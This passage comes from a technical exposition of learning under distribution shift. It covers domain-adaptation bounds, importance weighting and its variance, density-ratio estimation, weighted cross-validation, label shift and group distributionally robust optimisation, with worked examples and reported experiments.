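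A few labels from Q make the bound depend less on these quantities. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analyse a learner that minimises α times the error on Q plus (1 − α) times the error on P. For any rule, this weighted error differs from the error on Q by at most (1 − α)(½ d_HΔH + λ), so the distance between the distributions matters less as α approaches 1. However, a larger α also makes the learner rely more on the small sample from Q.

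The red pixel example shows why the bound is often vacuous. The animal-only rule and the XOR rule never disagree on P and always disagree on Q, so half the divergence is 1. The animal-only rule makes no errors on either distribution, so λ is 0, but the bound only guarantees that its error on Q is at most 100%. The bound cannot be tighter because it applies to every rule in H, including the XOR rule, whose error on Q is 100%. Aaronson and colleagues think the condition for a useful bound is almost never met in cases people care about in practice.

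### What no algorithm can do without labels from Q

An algorithm that uses the unlabelled inputs from Q to choose its rule, and not only to judge it afterwards, still needs both a small HΔH-divergence and a small λ. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, even under covariate shift, no algorithm without labels from Q is guaranteed to succeed if only one of these two assumptions holds.

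A small λ is not enough. Suppose the animal-only rule is correct in one world and the XOR rule is correct in another. In each world the relation between image and label is the same in training and test, so covariate shift holds, and some rule in the class is perfect on both P and Q, so λ is zero. A learner given labelled images with red pixels and unlabelled images with yellow ones receives the same data in both worlds. Any answer it gives for a yellow-pixel image is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its error rates on these images in the two worlds add up to 100%, and at least one is 50% or more.

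A small divergence does not guarantee low test error either. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* gives an example in which training and test inputs alternate along a line. Suppose there are 1,000 of each, with every training input labelled 0 and every test input labelled 1. H contains the rules that output 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Two such rules disagree on an interval, and the numbers of training and test inputs in any interval differ by at most one, so half the divergence is at most 0.001. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both distributions. Yet the threshold that best fits the training data misclassifies almost every test input.

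That example depends on labels that flip back and forth between neighbouring inputs, which is rare in real data. The theorem shows only that the covariate shift assumption does not rule out such labels. Excluding them requires a further assumption, such as a limit on how quickly the label can change as the input changes.

Even where adaptation is possible, the total number of examples it requires can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, according to Ben-David and Urner in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*. This can happen even under very strong assumptions about how P and Q are related and with a small class that contains a perfect rule for Q. They also describe settings in which most of these examples can be unlabelled inputs from Q, while the number of labelled training examples depends only on the VC dimension, as usual.

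### Overlap on the features that matter

The weight-ratio bound, the PAC bound that allows for the overlap ρ between P and Q, needs a sample of order VCdim/(ερ). It is useful only if anything common in test occurs at least occasionally in training. Suppose one training image in 1,000 had a yellow pixel, and the images were otherwise like the test images. Then ρ would be 0.001, and 3,000 training images would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that exposed the XOR rule. But in the original example ρ is zero, so the bound gives no guarantee.

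Aaronson and colleagues get around this by asking for overlap only on some of the features. Suppose each input has n features, and call a rule k-sparse if it depends on at most k of them. Let d be the largest VC dimension that the class can have once the k features are fixed. If the true rule is k-sparse, then a sample of order

(d + k log n) / ε,

again up to a logarithmic factor, is enough for the following guarantee. With high probability, every k-sparse rule that fits all the training data has an error of at most ε on every test distribution that matches P on the features used by the true rule and by the learned rule. All other features may change in any way. The learner does not need to know which features the true rule uses.

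The term k log n comes from searching for the right features, and it grows slowly with n. Going from 1,000 features to a million only doubles log n. The rest of the proof relies on the fact that whether the learned rule is right on a given input depends only on the features that it and the true rule use. If those features have the same joint distribution under P and Q, the learned rule has the same error rate under both, so the ordinary PAC bound applies to both.

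In the grue puzzle, the features are the time and whether the stone is an emerald or a sapphire. The rule "emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" uses only the type of stone, while the grue version also uses the time. A learner that considers only 1-sparse rules, which use a single feature, will never pick the grue version. Its guarantee for the green rule also covers 2031, because that rule does not depend on time.

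A learner can fail in test even when P and Q match on every feature that the true rule uses. In the red pixel example, let x₁ be the animal and x₂ the pixel colour, with x₂ = 0 throughout training and x₂ = 1 throughout test. The true rule is x₁, and cats are as common in test as in training, so P and Q match on x₁. But a learner that can use both features might pick x₁ XOR x₂, which fits the training data perfectly and is always wrong in test. The theorem gives no guarantee for this rule because the rule uses x₂, whose distribution has changed.

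Rules that fit the same training data can have guarantees for different sets of test distributions. A modeller with unlabelled inputs from the test distribution Q can check whether the features in the learned rule have shifted, but generally doesn't know which features the true rule uses.

The joint distribution of the features must also match between training and test. Suppose x₁ is the animal and x₂ is now the background, indoors or outdoors. Cats and dogs are equally common in both training and test. In training, every cat is indoors and every dog outdoors, and in test this is reversed. Each feature on its own has the same distribution in training and test, but the rule "indoors means cat" fits the training data perfectly and is always wrong in test. Preferring sparse rules does not favour the animal over the background, because a rule based on either one is 1-sparse. Sparsity helps against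 rules that add an unnecessary feature, but not against rules that replace the right feature with a spurious one.

When the overlap on the relevant features is only partial, with a weight ratio of at least r, the required sample grows by a factor of about 1/r. If no rule is perfect, the guarantee weakens to an error on Q of at most (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest training error in the class. With opt = 1%, λ = 2% and r = 0.1, the bound is 30% plus ε.

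Aaronson and colleagues also tried sparsity on US census data from 2024. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether a person in California earned more than $50,000, and tested it on Texas. The inputs had 711 columns, many not obviously relevant to income. A penalty on the size of the coefficients set many coefficients to zero, and weakening the penalty let the model use more columns. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on high and low earners.

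| Columns used, on average | Balanced accuracy, held-out Californians | Balanced accuracy, Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaked at about 102 columns. Choosing the model with the best accuracy on held-out Californians would have given accuracy in Texas only 0.6 points below that peak. When the penalty was close to zero, accuracy in Texas was more than nine points below its peak, while accuracy in California barely changed. The comparison covers one pair of states, and Aaronson and colleagues claim only an association. They compared the states one column at a time, which does not test the theorem's condition on the joint distribution.

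### Who chooses the features?

One objection is that sparsity depends on a list of features that someone has to supply. The red-pixel argument counts "is a cat" as one feature, but a camera records pixels, and no single pixel shows whether the animal is a cat. Goodman's point about language applies too. Define a new feature g that equals 1 for emeralds and 0 for sapphires until 2030, and the reverse after that. If the features are time and g, the grue rule needs only g and the green rule needs both, so a preference for sparsity now favours grue.

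Aaronson and colleagues reply with a version of the theorem that does not depend on the choice of axes. The rule may depend on any k weighted sums of the features, instead of k features from a list. P and Q then have to match on the weighted sums that the true rule and the learned rule use. Rotating the data changes the weights but not the number of sums, so a rule that is simple in one set of axes is equally simple in any other.

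For this more general class, the VC dimension can grow in proportion to n instead of log n, because even with k = 1 the class can include every rule that splits the inputs with a flat boundary. With 1,000 features, the term is about 1,000, compared with about 7 in the sparse version. The VC dimension can even be infinite unless one restricts what the rule does with the weighted sums. Networks of piecewise-polynomial units, which include most of the common types, satisfy such a restriction.

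The reply covers rotations and other linear changes of description, which are the ones that matter for a network whose first layer mixes its inputs. It does not answer Goodman, because g is not a weighted sum of time and stone type.

Appealing to simplicity in general does not help either. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any ranking of rules can count as a preference for simplicity, since some language will give the favoured rules the shortest descriptions. Past experience cannot justify the first such preference, because a learner needs some bias to draw any conclusion about the next task from earlier ones. They propose favouring rules that have short descriptions given everything the learner already knows. This makes the bias explicit and ties it to available information, but the bias still does not come from the data.

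A modeller can also use knowledge of the task to specify which changes to an input leave its label unchanged. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, assume that Q comes from applying one of a known set of transformations to the inputs from P. Their learner picks the rule whose highest training error across these transformations is lowest. If the set includes repainting the top-left pixel yellow, the XOR rule gets every repainted image wrong, so the learner rejects that rule.

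The required sample size is of order d/ε², where d is the VC dimension of the class of rules that transform the input and then apply a rule from H. This class is no richer than H when the transformations are linear, such as masking part of an image, and H consists of networks with a linear first layer, but in other cases it can be far richer.

### When data from the test distribution are needed

Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, asked when training data alone can settle the choice of features, and when data from Q are needed. They start with a set of feature maps, which are ways of summarising the input, such as keeping one reading and dropping the rest. They assume that at least one map in the set meets three conditions:

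- It keeps all the information needed for the best possible predictions on P, with a clear gap between the classes.
- It places every test input close to some training input.
- Where training and test inputs land close together, the best label is the same for both.

The assumption is close to that of invariant risk minimisation, a method for learning from several domains, but here there is only one training distribution. A learner that knew a good map could classify each test input from its nearest training examples. Finding the map is difficult, and the data from P can test only the first condition.

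In the pneumonia example, suppose that one of the two readings, oxygen or the protein, is enough for a perfect diagnosis in both hospitals, but the modeller does not know which. If only the protein separates the sick from the well in the training hospital, the modeller can rule out oxygen from the training data alone. In general, training data are enough when every map that meets the first condition also meets the other two.

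Now suppose both readings separate the sick from the well in training, but oxygen readings at the new hospital all lie far outside the training range. Unlabelled records from that hospital then rule out oxygen, because it fails the second condition. Unlabelled data suffice when every map that meets the first two conditions also meets the third. This is true in the red-pixel example, where a map that keeps the pixel colour puts every yellow-pixel image far from the training images, but a map that keeps only the animal does not. This does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because assuming that some map meets all three conditions excludes the world in which the XOR rule is correct.

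Finally, suppose both readings predict pneumonia correctly in training and stay within the training range at the new hospital, but disagree there. Patients whose oxygen suggests pneumonia have normal protein, and patients whose protein suggests pneumonia have normal oxygen. Only labelled records from the new hospital can show which reading to trust, though a single diagnosis is enough in this noise-free example.

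Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, in the sense that a learner that succeeds without them will fail on some other problem that also satisfies the paper's assumption. When labels from Q are needed, the number depends mainly on how rich the set of maps is. For maps that keep K of D coordinates, it is of order K log D/ε², up to a factor that grows with the logarithm of the training sample size. This can be far fewer than a learner would need to fit a model from scratch, because it uses these labels only to choose among the maps and relies on the training data for everything else.

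## Importance weighting

Unlabelled records from the test hospital show which inputs are common there, but not which patients are ill. Importance weighting uses this information to correct a misspecified model. It multiplies the loss on each training example by the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), so examples resembling the test inputs count for more.

### The weighting identity

Write L for the loss of a predictor f on an example (x, y). The risk under Q is an average over Q's inputs and Q's labels. Under covariate shift, we can replace Q's distribution of the label given the input with P's. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) then gives

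R_Q(f) = ∫∫ q(x) p(y|x) L dy dx = ∫∫ [q(x)/p(x)] p(x) p(y|x) L dy dx = E_P[w(x) L].

The average weighted loss on the training data is therefore an unbiased estimate of the risk under Q, and it needs no labels from Q. Choosing the predictor that minimises it is a form of ERM that aims at the right distribution. The derivation depends on three conditions:

- **Covariate shift.** If the label given the input also changes, the weighted average settles at the risk for an imaginary population with Q's inputs and P's labels. In the high-altitude city, for example, the weights would emphasise coastal patients with low oxygen, who are more often ill.
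- **Coverage.** Every input that can occur under Q must be possible under P. Otherwise part of Q contributes nothing to the weighted average.
- **A known or estimable ratio.** In practice the modeller nearly always has to estimate w, usually from unlabelled inputs.

### A worked example

In the earlier example, the true function is y = x², the fitted model is a straight line, and the training inputs are uniform on [0, 1]. If the test inputs have density 2x on the same interval, large values are more common in testing than in training. The training density is p(x) = 1, so the weight is w(x) = 2x.

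Unweighted least squares converges to y = x − 1/6, as before. Its risk under Q is 1/180, the same as its risk in training, because the line's squared error is symmetric around x = 1/2 and the extra errors on one side cancel the savings on the other. Weighted least squares uses the averages under Q, which are 2/3 for x, 1/2 for x² and 2/5 for x³. The slope converges to

Cov_Q(x, x²)/Var_Q(x) = (2/5 − 1/3)/(1/2 − 4/9) = (1/15)/(1/18) = 1.2,

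and the intercept to 1/2 − 1.2 × 2/3 = −0.3. The line y = 1.2x − 0.3 has a risk of 1/300 under Q, which is 40% lower.

The correction makes the estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted examples have more influence than the rest. If each label has independent noise with variance σ², the weighted average of the noise has variance σ²E_P[w²]/n. An unweighted average of n/E_P[w²] examples would have the same variance, so statisticians call n/E_P[w²] the effective sample size. Here E_P[w²] is the integral of 4x² from 0 to 1, which is 4/3, so the effective sample size is 0.75n.

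That figure is a rule of thumb, and the exact increase in error depends on the model. With noise of variance 1, estimation error adds about 2/n to the test risk of the unweighted line and 2.4/n to that of the weighted one. In the limit of large n, the weighted line's test risk is lower by 1/180 − 1/300 = 1/450, so weighting reduces test risk once there are more than about 180 examples.

### How fast the variance grows

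The shift in this example is mild. Now suppose the training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the test inputs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and the same variance. The density ratio is w(x) = exp(μx − μ²/2), and its second moment under the training distribution is E_P[w²] = exp(μ²).

| Shift μ, in standard deviations | E_P[w²] | Effective size of 10,000 examples |
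|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3,700 |
| 2 | 55 | 180 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 1.2 |

Small shifts in many features together cause the same problem. If 100 independent features each move by 0.3 standard deviations, E_P[w²] is exp(100 × 0.09), again about 8,100, though a plot of any single feature would show little change.

If the straight line is the right model, weighting adds variance without reducing bias. With noise of variance 1 and μ = 3, estimation error adds about 11/n to the test risk of the unweighted line. Weighting multiplies that by exp(μ²), to about 89,000/n.

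The spread of the inputs matters as well as their mean. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri show in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* that for two normal distributions, E_P[w²] is finite only if the training standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the test one. If the training inputs have a standard deviation of 1 and the test inputs 10, with the same mean, the weight of the most extreme training example grows almost in proportion to the sample size, so a few extreme examples dominate the fit however much data there is.

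### Learning bounds

Cortes and colleagues turn this into a guarantee, assuming that w is known and the loss lies between 0 and 1. Let M be the largest weight and R̂_w(f) the average weighted loss on n training examples. For a fixed predictor f, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_Q(f) ≤ R̂_w(f) + 2M log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 E_P[w²] log(1/δ)/n).

The bound holds simultaneously for all N predictors in a finite class if log(N/δ) replaces log(1/δ). The largest weight appears only in a term that shrinks like 1/n, so the second moment matters most in a large sample.

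In the nursing-home example, the weight is 100 for patients over 90 and 0 for everyone else, so weighting effectively discards 99% of the records. M and E_P[w²] are both 100. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the bound allows the test risk to exceed the weighted training loss by up to 0.26. Without a shift, the margin would be 0.025.

A lower bound suggests that this dependence on E_P[w²] is real. If the weights are bounded but vary enough for the sample size, and the class includes a predictor that is wrong on every input, then with at least a fixed probability some predictor's weighted loss differs from its true test risk by √((E_P[w²] − 1)/4n) or more. The guaranteed probability is only about 1 in 840, so the result concerns the rate at which errors shrink more than their typical size.

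When the weights are unbounded but E_P[w²] is finite, Cortes and colleagues still obtain a bound, but it shrinks like n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes more than six times as much data, instead of four times as much.

They also tested the method on a two-dimensional classification problem in which the training and test inputs came from different mixtures of normal distributions. When the training spread was 0.75 times the test spread, just above the threshold of 0.71, weighted learning succeeded fairly quickly. When the training spread was 0.3 times the test spread, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples.

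### Clipping and flattening the weights

Since the variance comes from the largest weights, many practitioners cap them by replacing w(x) with min(w(x), D) for some threshold D. The capped weights no longer satisfy the identity, so the estimate is biased. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bias is at most E_P[w − min(w, D)], the share of Q's probability that the capped weights leave out.

In the normal example with μ = 2, a cap of D = 10 cuts the second moment of the weights from 55 to 3.3. The capped weights leave out 28% of Q, so the estimated risk can be too low by up to 0.28. All the missing share lies at the far end of the test distribution, where training examples are rarest.

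Shimodaira flattened the weights by raising each one to a power λ between 0 and 1, where λ = 0 gives ordinary ERM and λ = 1 gives full density-ratio weighting. In the normal example, w(x) raised to the power λ is proportional to the density ratio for a test mean of λμ. With μ = 2 and λ = 1/2, the model is therefore fitted to a population halfway between training and test, and the weights increase the variance as much as a one-standard-deviation shift would.

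A third option is to sort the examples by weight, divide them into groups, and give every example its group's average weight. Cortes and colleagues found that this converged faster than using the exact weights in the easier version of their classification problem. Capping made no difference until they capped the largest 1% of weights, and then it made performance worse. They expect capping to be less useful when the large weights are correct than when they come from errors in estimating w.

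Capping has better theoretical guarantees if the threshold rises with the sample size. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) studied kernel ridge regression with unbounded weights whose moments do not grow too quickly. With a suitable threshold, the convergence rate comes arbitrarily close to the best rate achievable without shift. But the right threshold depends on how heavy the tail of w is and how smooth the target function is, and a modeller seldom knows either.

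Dividing the weights by their sum is another common adjustment. It prevents any weight from exceeding 1 but makes the estimate slightly biased. An example that has most of the total weight before the division still has most of it afterwards.

### Estimating the density ratio

Sugiyama and colleagues warned in their 2008 paper that estimating p and q separately and dividing to get w tends to work poorly, because density estimation is hard, particularly with many features. Division also magnifies the error wherever the estimate of p is close to zero.

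A popular alternative is to train a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. Let η(x) be its estimate of the probability that x is a test input, and let n_P and n_Q be the numbers of training and test inputs it learned from. By Bayes' rule,

w(x) = (n_P/n_Q) × η(x)/(1 − η(x)).

With equal numbers of each, η = 0.8 gives a weight of 4. When the classifier is nearly certain, an error in η of less than one percentage point can change the weight about tenfold, since η = 0.99 gives 99 and η = 0.999 gives 999. *KMM-CP* (2026), which applies weighting to prediction sets with a guaranteed hit rate, warns that this approach is sensitive to how well the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, and that the weights have high variance when P and Q overlap little.

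Kernel mean matching looks for weights that make averages over the training inputs equal to averages over the test inputs, without using densities. In the 2x example, the weights have to raise the average of x from 1/2 to 2/3, the average of x² from 1/3 to 1/2, and so on. A kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, lets the method match a very large family of such averages at once.

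Sugiyama and colleagues instead model w directly, without modelling p or q. They choose the w for which w(x)p(x) is closest to q(x) in KL divergence. To do this, they maximise the average of log w(x) over the test inputs while keeping the average of w(x) over the training inputs at 1. The modeller can use test inputs held back from this fit to choose settings such as the kernel width.

Recent work has focused on inputs with many features and on unbounded ratios. In *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) build the ratio from functions of one-dimensional projections, which are weighted sums of the features. Estimating a function of one variable takes far less data than estimating a function of hundreds. They prove that the estimate converges to the true ratio and report better results than existing methods in several applications.

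Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, start from the ratio of q to a mixture of p and q. If the mixture is half and half, this relative ratio is 2w/(w + 1), which never exceeds 2, however large w is. They estimate it by a form of kernel mean matching, cap the estimate, and convert it back to w. The cap is needed because small errors in a relative ratio close to 2 become large errors in w. For example, a relative ratio of 1.98 gives w = 99, and 1.998 gives w = 999.

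They also prove that regression with these estimated weights converges at a nearly optimal rate if the number of unlabelled inputs grows as a power of the number of labelled examples. A higher power extends the result to a wider range of target functions. This condition is often realistic, since unlabelled inputs are usually easy to collect.

The variance problem remains even when the density ratio is known exactly. With 100 features that each shift by 0.3 standard deviations, 10,000 records weighted by the exact ratio have an effective sample size of about one.

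### Weighted cross-validation

The modeller still has to choose how much to flatten the weights and how complex to make the model. Ordinary cross-validation is biased here because its held-out examples come from P. In the 2x example, it would score the unweighted line at 1/180 and the weighted line at 1/100, and so select the wrong one.

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proposed weighting the held-out losses by w as well. The scores in the example then become 1/180 and 1/300, so the weighted line is selected. A held-out example is independent of the model trained on the others, so by the weighting identity, the expected value of its weighted loss is that model's test risk. If each example is held out in turn, the average weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the test risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples.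 This is true for any loss, model or training method, as long as w is known and finite.

They compared weighted and ordinary cross-validation on a straight line fitted to 150 noisy points from a curve, with training inputs centred at 1 and test inputs at 2. They used each method to choose the flattening exponent λ from eleven values between 0 and 1. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.077 with weighted cross-validation and 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation. Choosing λ with knowledge of the test error would have given 0.069.

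Results on real data were less striking. The task was to use the electrical activity of a person's brain to predict which of two movements they intended, with 14 data sets from five people. Signals change between recording sessions, so the weights were estimated from unlabelled signals in the new session. The weighted classifier, with λ chosen by weighted cross-validation, had a lower error than the unweighted one on five data sets, a higher error on one, and the same error on eight. The gains ranged from 0.6 to 5 percentage points, and the largest was on a test set of only 30 examples. The inputs had between two and six features, so the experiment provides little evidence about weighting in high dimensions.

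The weighted score can be unbiased and still inaccurate. When a few weights dominate, it is as noisy as the weighted fit, and a model can score best because it happened to do well on two or three examples.

### When the ratio is wrong

Gogolashvili and colleagues show that if an incorrect weight function v is itself the ratio of some distribution Q′ to P, the fitted predictor converges to the best one in the class for Q′. Unweighted fitting is the case in which Q′ is P. The next table gives the limits in the 2x example for several weight functions.

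| Weights | Fitted line with unlimited data | Risk under Q |
|---|---|---|
| None | y = x − 1/6 | 1/180 |
| 2x (correct) | y = 1.2x − 0.3 | 1/300 |
| 3x² (too steep) | y = 4x/3 − 0.4 | 1/225 |
| 2 − 2x (wrong direction) | y = 0.8x − 0.1 | 1/60 |

Weights that overstate the shift still give lower risk here than no weights, while weights that assume a shift in the wrong direction triple the risk. More labelled data does not correct either error, because each line already gives the limit as the number of labelled examples grows.

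The choice of weights matters less if the model is well-specified. The same predictor is then best for every Q′, so inaccurate weights still lead to it if they give some weight to every input that matters and do not vary too much. Gogolashvili and colleagues point out that it is then better to choose weights for low variance than for accuracy.

### When weighting helps

For parametric models, Ge and colleagues also bound the excess risk of weighted maximum likelihood, assuming that the density ratio w is bounded but allowing the model to be misspecified. Let H_w be the curvature of the test risk at its minimum, and let G_w be the average under P of w² times the squared slope of the loss at that minimum (a matrix when there are several parameters). Once n is large enough, the excess risk is at most a constant times Tr(G_w H_w⁻¹) log(d/δ)/n. Unlike the excess risk of the unweighted estimate,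 this goes to zero as n grows even when the model is misspecified.

They also prove that, in certain misspecified cases, no method can do better than this by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor. But they constructed those cases for the proof, choosing the input distributions, the true relations and the model class together, so another method may beat weighting in other misspecified problems. Their lower bound for well-specified models is far more general.

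Whether kernel regression needs importance weights depends on whether its function class contains the true regression function. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) assumes that it does, and uses weights only when the density ratio w is unbounded. In that case, for a kernel equivalent to a linear model with D features, capped weights give an error of order D·E_P[w²]/n, up to logarithmic factors. This is the number of features divided by the effective sample size, n/E_P[w²].

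Gogolashvili and colleagues deal with the case that Ma and colleagues leave out, where the best function in the class differs between P and Q. Unweighted regression then converges to the best function for P, so importance weighting is necessary. This can happen with linear and polynomial kernels, a fixed number of random features, and kernels derived from networks of finite width, but not with a class rich enough to approximate any function, such as that of the Gaussian kernel.

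Their simulations roughly agree. The training inputs were centred at 0 and the test inputs at 1.5. With a Gaussian kernel and a smooth target function, the unweighted fit was slightly better than the weighted one. When the target was almost a step function, weighting helped, even though a Gaussian kernel can approximate a step given enough data. A function class can therefore be rich enough in theory and still behave like a misspecified one at a realistic sample size. When fitting a straight line, the benefit of weighting was obvious.

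None of this settles the matter for deep networks, where the effect of the weights can fade during training.

Weights are also useful for evaluation. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) points out that weights may not be necessary to find the best predictor when the model is correctly specified, but they are generally necessary for an unbiased estimate of the predictor's test risk. A hospital could therefore fit its model without weights but use a weighted validation set to estimate the model's error at another hospital.

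### Weights for label shift

Under label shift, the weight w(y) = q(y)/p(y) depends only on the label. The derivation is the same with the roles of x and y exchanged. When pneumonia rises from 10% to 30% of patients, each sick patient in the training data gets a weight of 3 and each healthy one a weight of 7/9. E_P[w²] is 1.44, so the effective sample size is 69% of n. Some correction is necessary even for a well-specified model, unlike under covariate shift, because the probability of pneumonia given the readings has changed.

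The hospital can estimate these weights without new diagnoses. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and it flags 31% of the new patients. If s is the share of new patients with pneumonia, then 0.8s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.31, which gives s = 0.3. The method fails if the classifier flags sick and healthy patients at the same rate, because the share of patients flagged then doesn't depend on s.

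For a continuous label, such as length of stay, the unknown is a whole function instead of one number. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, recover it from the equation

q(x)/p(x) = ∫ w(y) p(y|x) dy,

where p(y|x) is the distribution of the label given the input in training. Small errors in the data can cause large errors in the solution, so they add a penalty that keeps w smooth. The error of their estimate shrinks like n^(−ι/(2ι+2)), where ι measures the smoothness of the true ratio, and no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. With ι = 1, the rate is n^(−1/4), and halving the error takes 16 times the data. Given enough data for this step, the final regression converges as fast as it would without a shift.

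## Minimising the worst-case risk

Importance weighting needs a known target. A hospital that builds a model for clinics it has not yet chosen has no test inputs to compare with its own. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the single target with a set U of candidate distributions around P, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the predictor f that minimises

max over Q in U of R_Q(f).

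Let V be the lowest worst-case risk over U that any predictor in the class achieves. If U contains the test distribution Q, the predictor that achieves V has a test risk of at most V, and no other predictor in the class has a lower guarantee of this kind. With a finite sample, the guarantee holds up to estimation error. It doesn't require the covariate shift assumption, because U may include distributions in which the conditional distribution of labels given inputs changes.

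Suppose 5% of the training hospital's patients have chronic lung disease, and the modeller has two candidate models.

| Model | Error, other patients (95%) | Error, lung patients (5%) | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% | 3.9% | 40% |
| B | 6% | 10% | 6.2% | 10% |

ERM picks A. If U contains every mixture of the two groups, DRO picks B, whose error cannot exceed 10% whatever the mixture at the next clinic. A's error would be 40% at a clinic that treats only lung patients. But A has the lower error wherever lung patients make up less than about 12% of the total, and at a clinic much like the training hospital, B's error is 2.3 percentage points higher than A's.

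### Group DRO

The risk under a mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group risks, so the worst mixture always consists of a single group. Minimising the worst-case risk over all mixtures therefore means minimising the risk of the worst group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave an algorithm for doing this with large networks. It needs a group label for every training example, but not for test examples. It keeps a weight q_g for each group and repeats four steps:

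1. Pick a group g at random, with equal chances, and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η × loss), where the loss is the model's loss on that example and η is a step size.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Take a gradient step that reduces the loss on the example, with the length of the step multiplied by q_g.

Suppose both weights start at 1/2, η is 1, and the losses equal model A's error rates. After one update for each group, the weight on the lung patients rises from 0.50 to 0.59. After ten updates each, it would reach 0.98 if the model stayed the same. But the model changes too, because the lung patients' losses now get most of the weight in training. Once the two groups have the same average loss, the weights stop drifting.

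For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. The algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

Giving the groups equal weight would also have selected B here, since its unweighted average error is 8% and A's is 21%. But weighting the groups doesn't always work. Suppose three models have error rates of 0% and 10%, 10% and 0%, and 6% and 6% on two groups. Under any fixed weights, one of the first two has an average error of 5% or less, so no choice of weights selects the third, which has the lowest worst-group error. Sagawa and colleagues show that when the loss is convex, some weights lead to the DRO solution, but finding them requires solving the DRO problem first.

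### The Waterbirds and CelebA experiments

To test the algorithm, Sagawa and colleagues made a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so the background is a spurious feature. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The second task was to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, which has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The smallest group was 1,387 blond men. The third task used MultiNLI and was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the training data, words such as "never" tend to go with contradictions.

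The table gives test accuracy after tuning each method for its worst group.

| Dataset | ERM, average / worst group | Equal group weights, average / worst group | Group DRO, average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

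On the two image tasks, most of the gain over ERM came from giving the groups equal weight, and group DRO added another 3 to 6 points. On MultiNLI, equal weighting did not help.

These gains depended on strong regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. With standard settings, the networks fitted nearly every training example, which left almost no loss for group DRO to shift weight towards. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1%, the same as ERM's. Raising the penalty on large parameters to 1,000 times its default increased group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.7% but reduced ERM's to 37.8%.

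Overfitting is also worse for small groups. In the regularised Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group, but by 1 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the size of the group and C is a constant chosen by validation. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

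Later experiments broadly reproduced these results. *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) reran group DRO on CelebA and got a worst-group accuracy of 42.0% with a weak penalty and 85.4% with a strong one. The paper's own optimiser reached 86.1% with the weak penalty, but its average accuracy was about four points lower. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected biased models better than retraining only the last layer, though it took longer to train. On one synthetic dataset, the biased model misclassified nearly every minority example. Group DRO classified about half of them correctly but lost some accuracy on the majority.

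Group DRO does not always outperform simple weighting. For CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments, *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists a worst-group accuracy of 72.0% for weighting by group and 70.0% for group DRO. The difference is about as large as the uncertainty in either figure.

The set of mixtures also leaves out changes within each group. If the next clinic's lung patients are older than the training hospital's, model B's error on them may exceed the 10% bound. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) allows for change within groups as well as between them. In a test that changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of most earlier methods fell notably, while the hierarchical method stayed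 accurate.

### Divergence balls

Without group labels, a modeller can define U as the set of all distributions within some distance of P. Let w be the density ratio between Q and P, now for inputs and labels together, and let L be the loss of f on an example. If the distance is a divergence, U is a divergence ball, which limits how much w can differ from 1.

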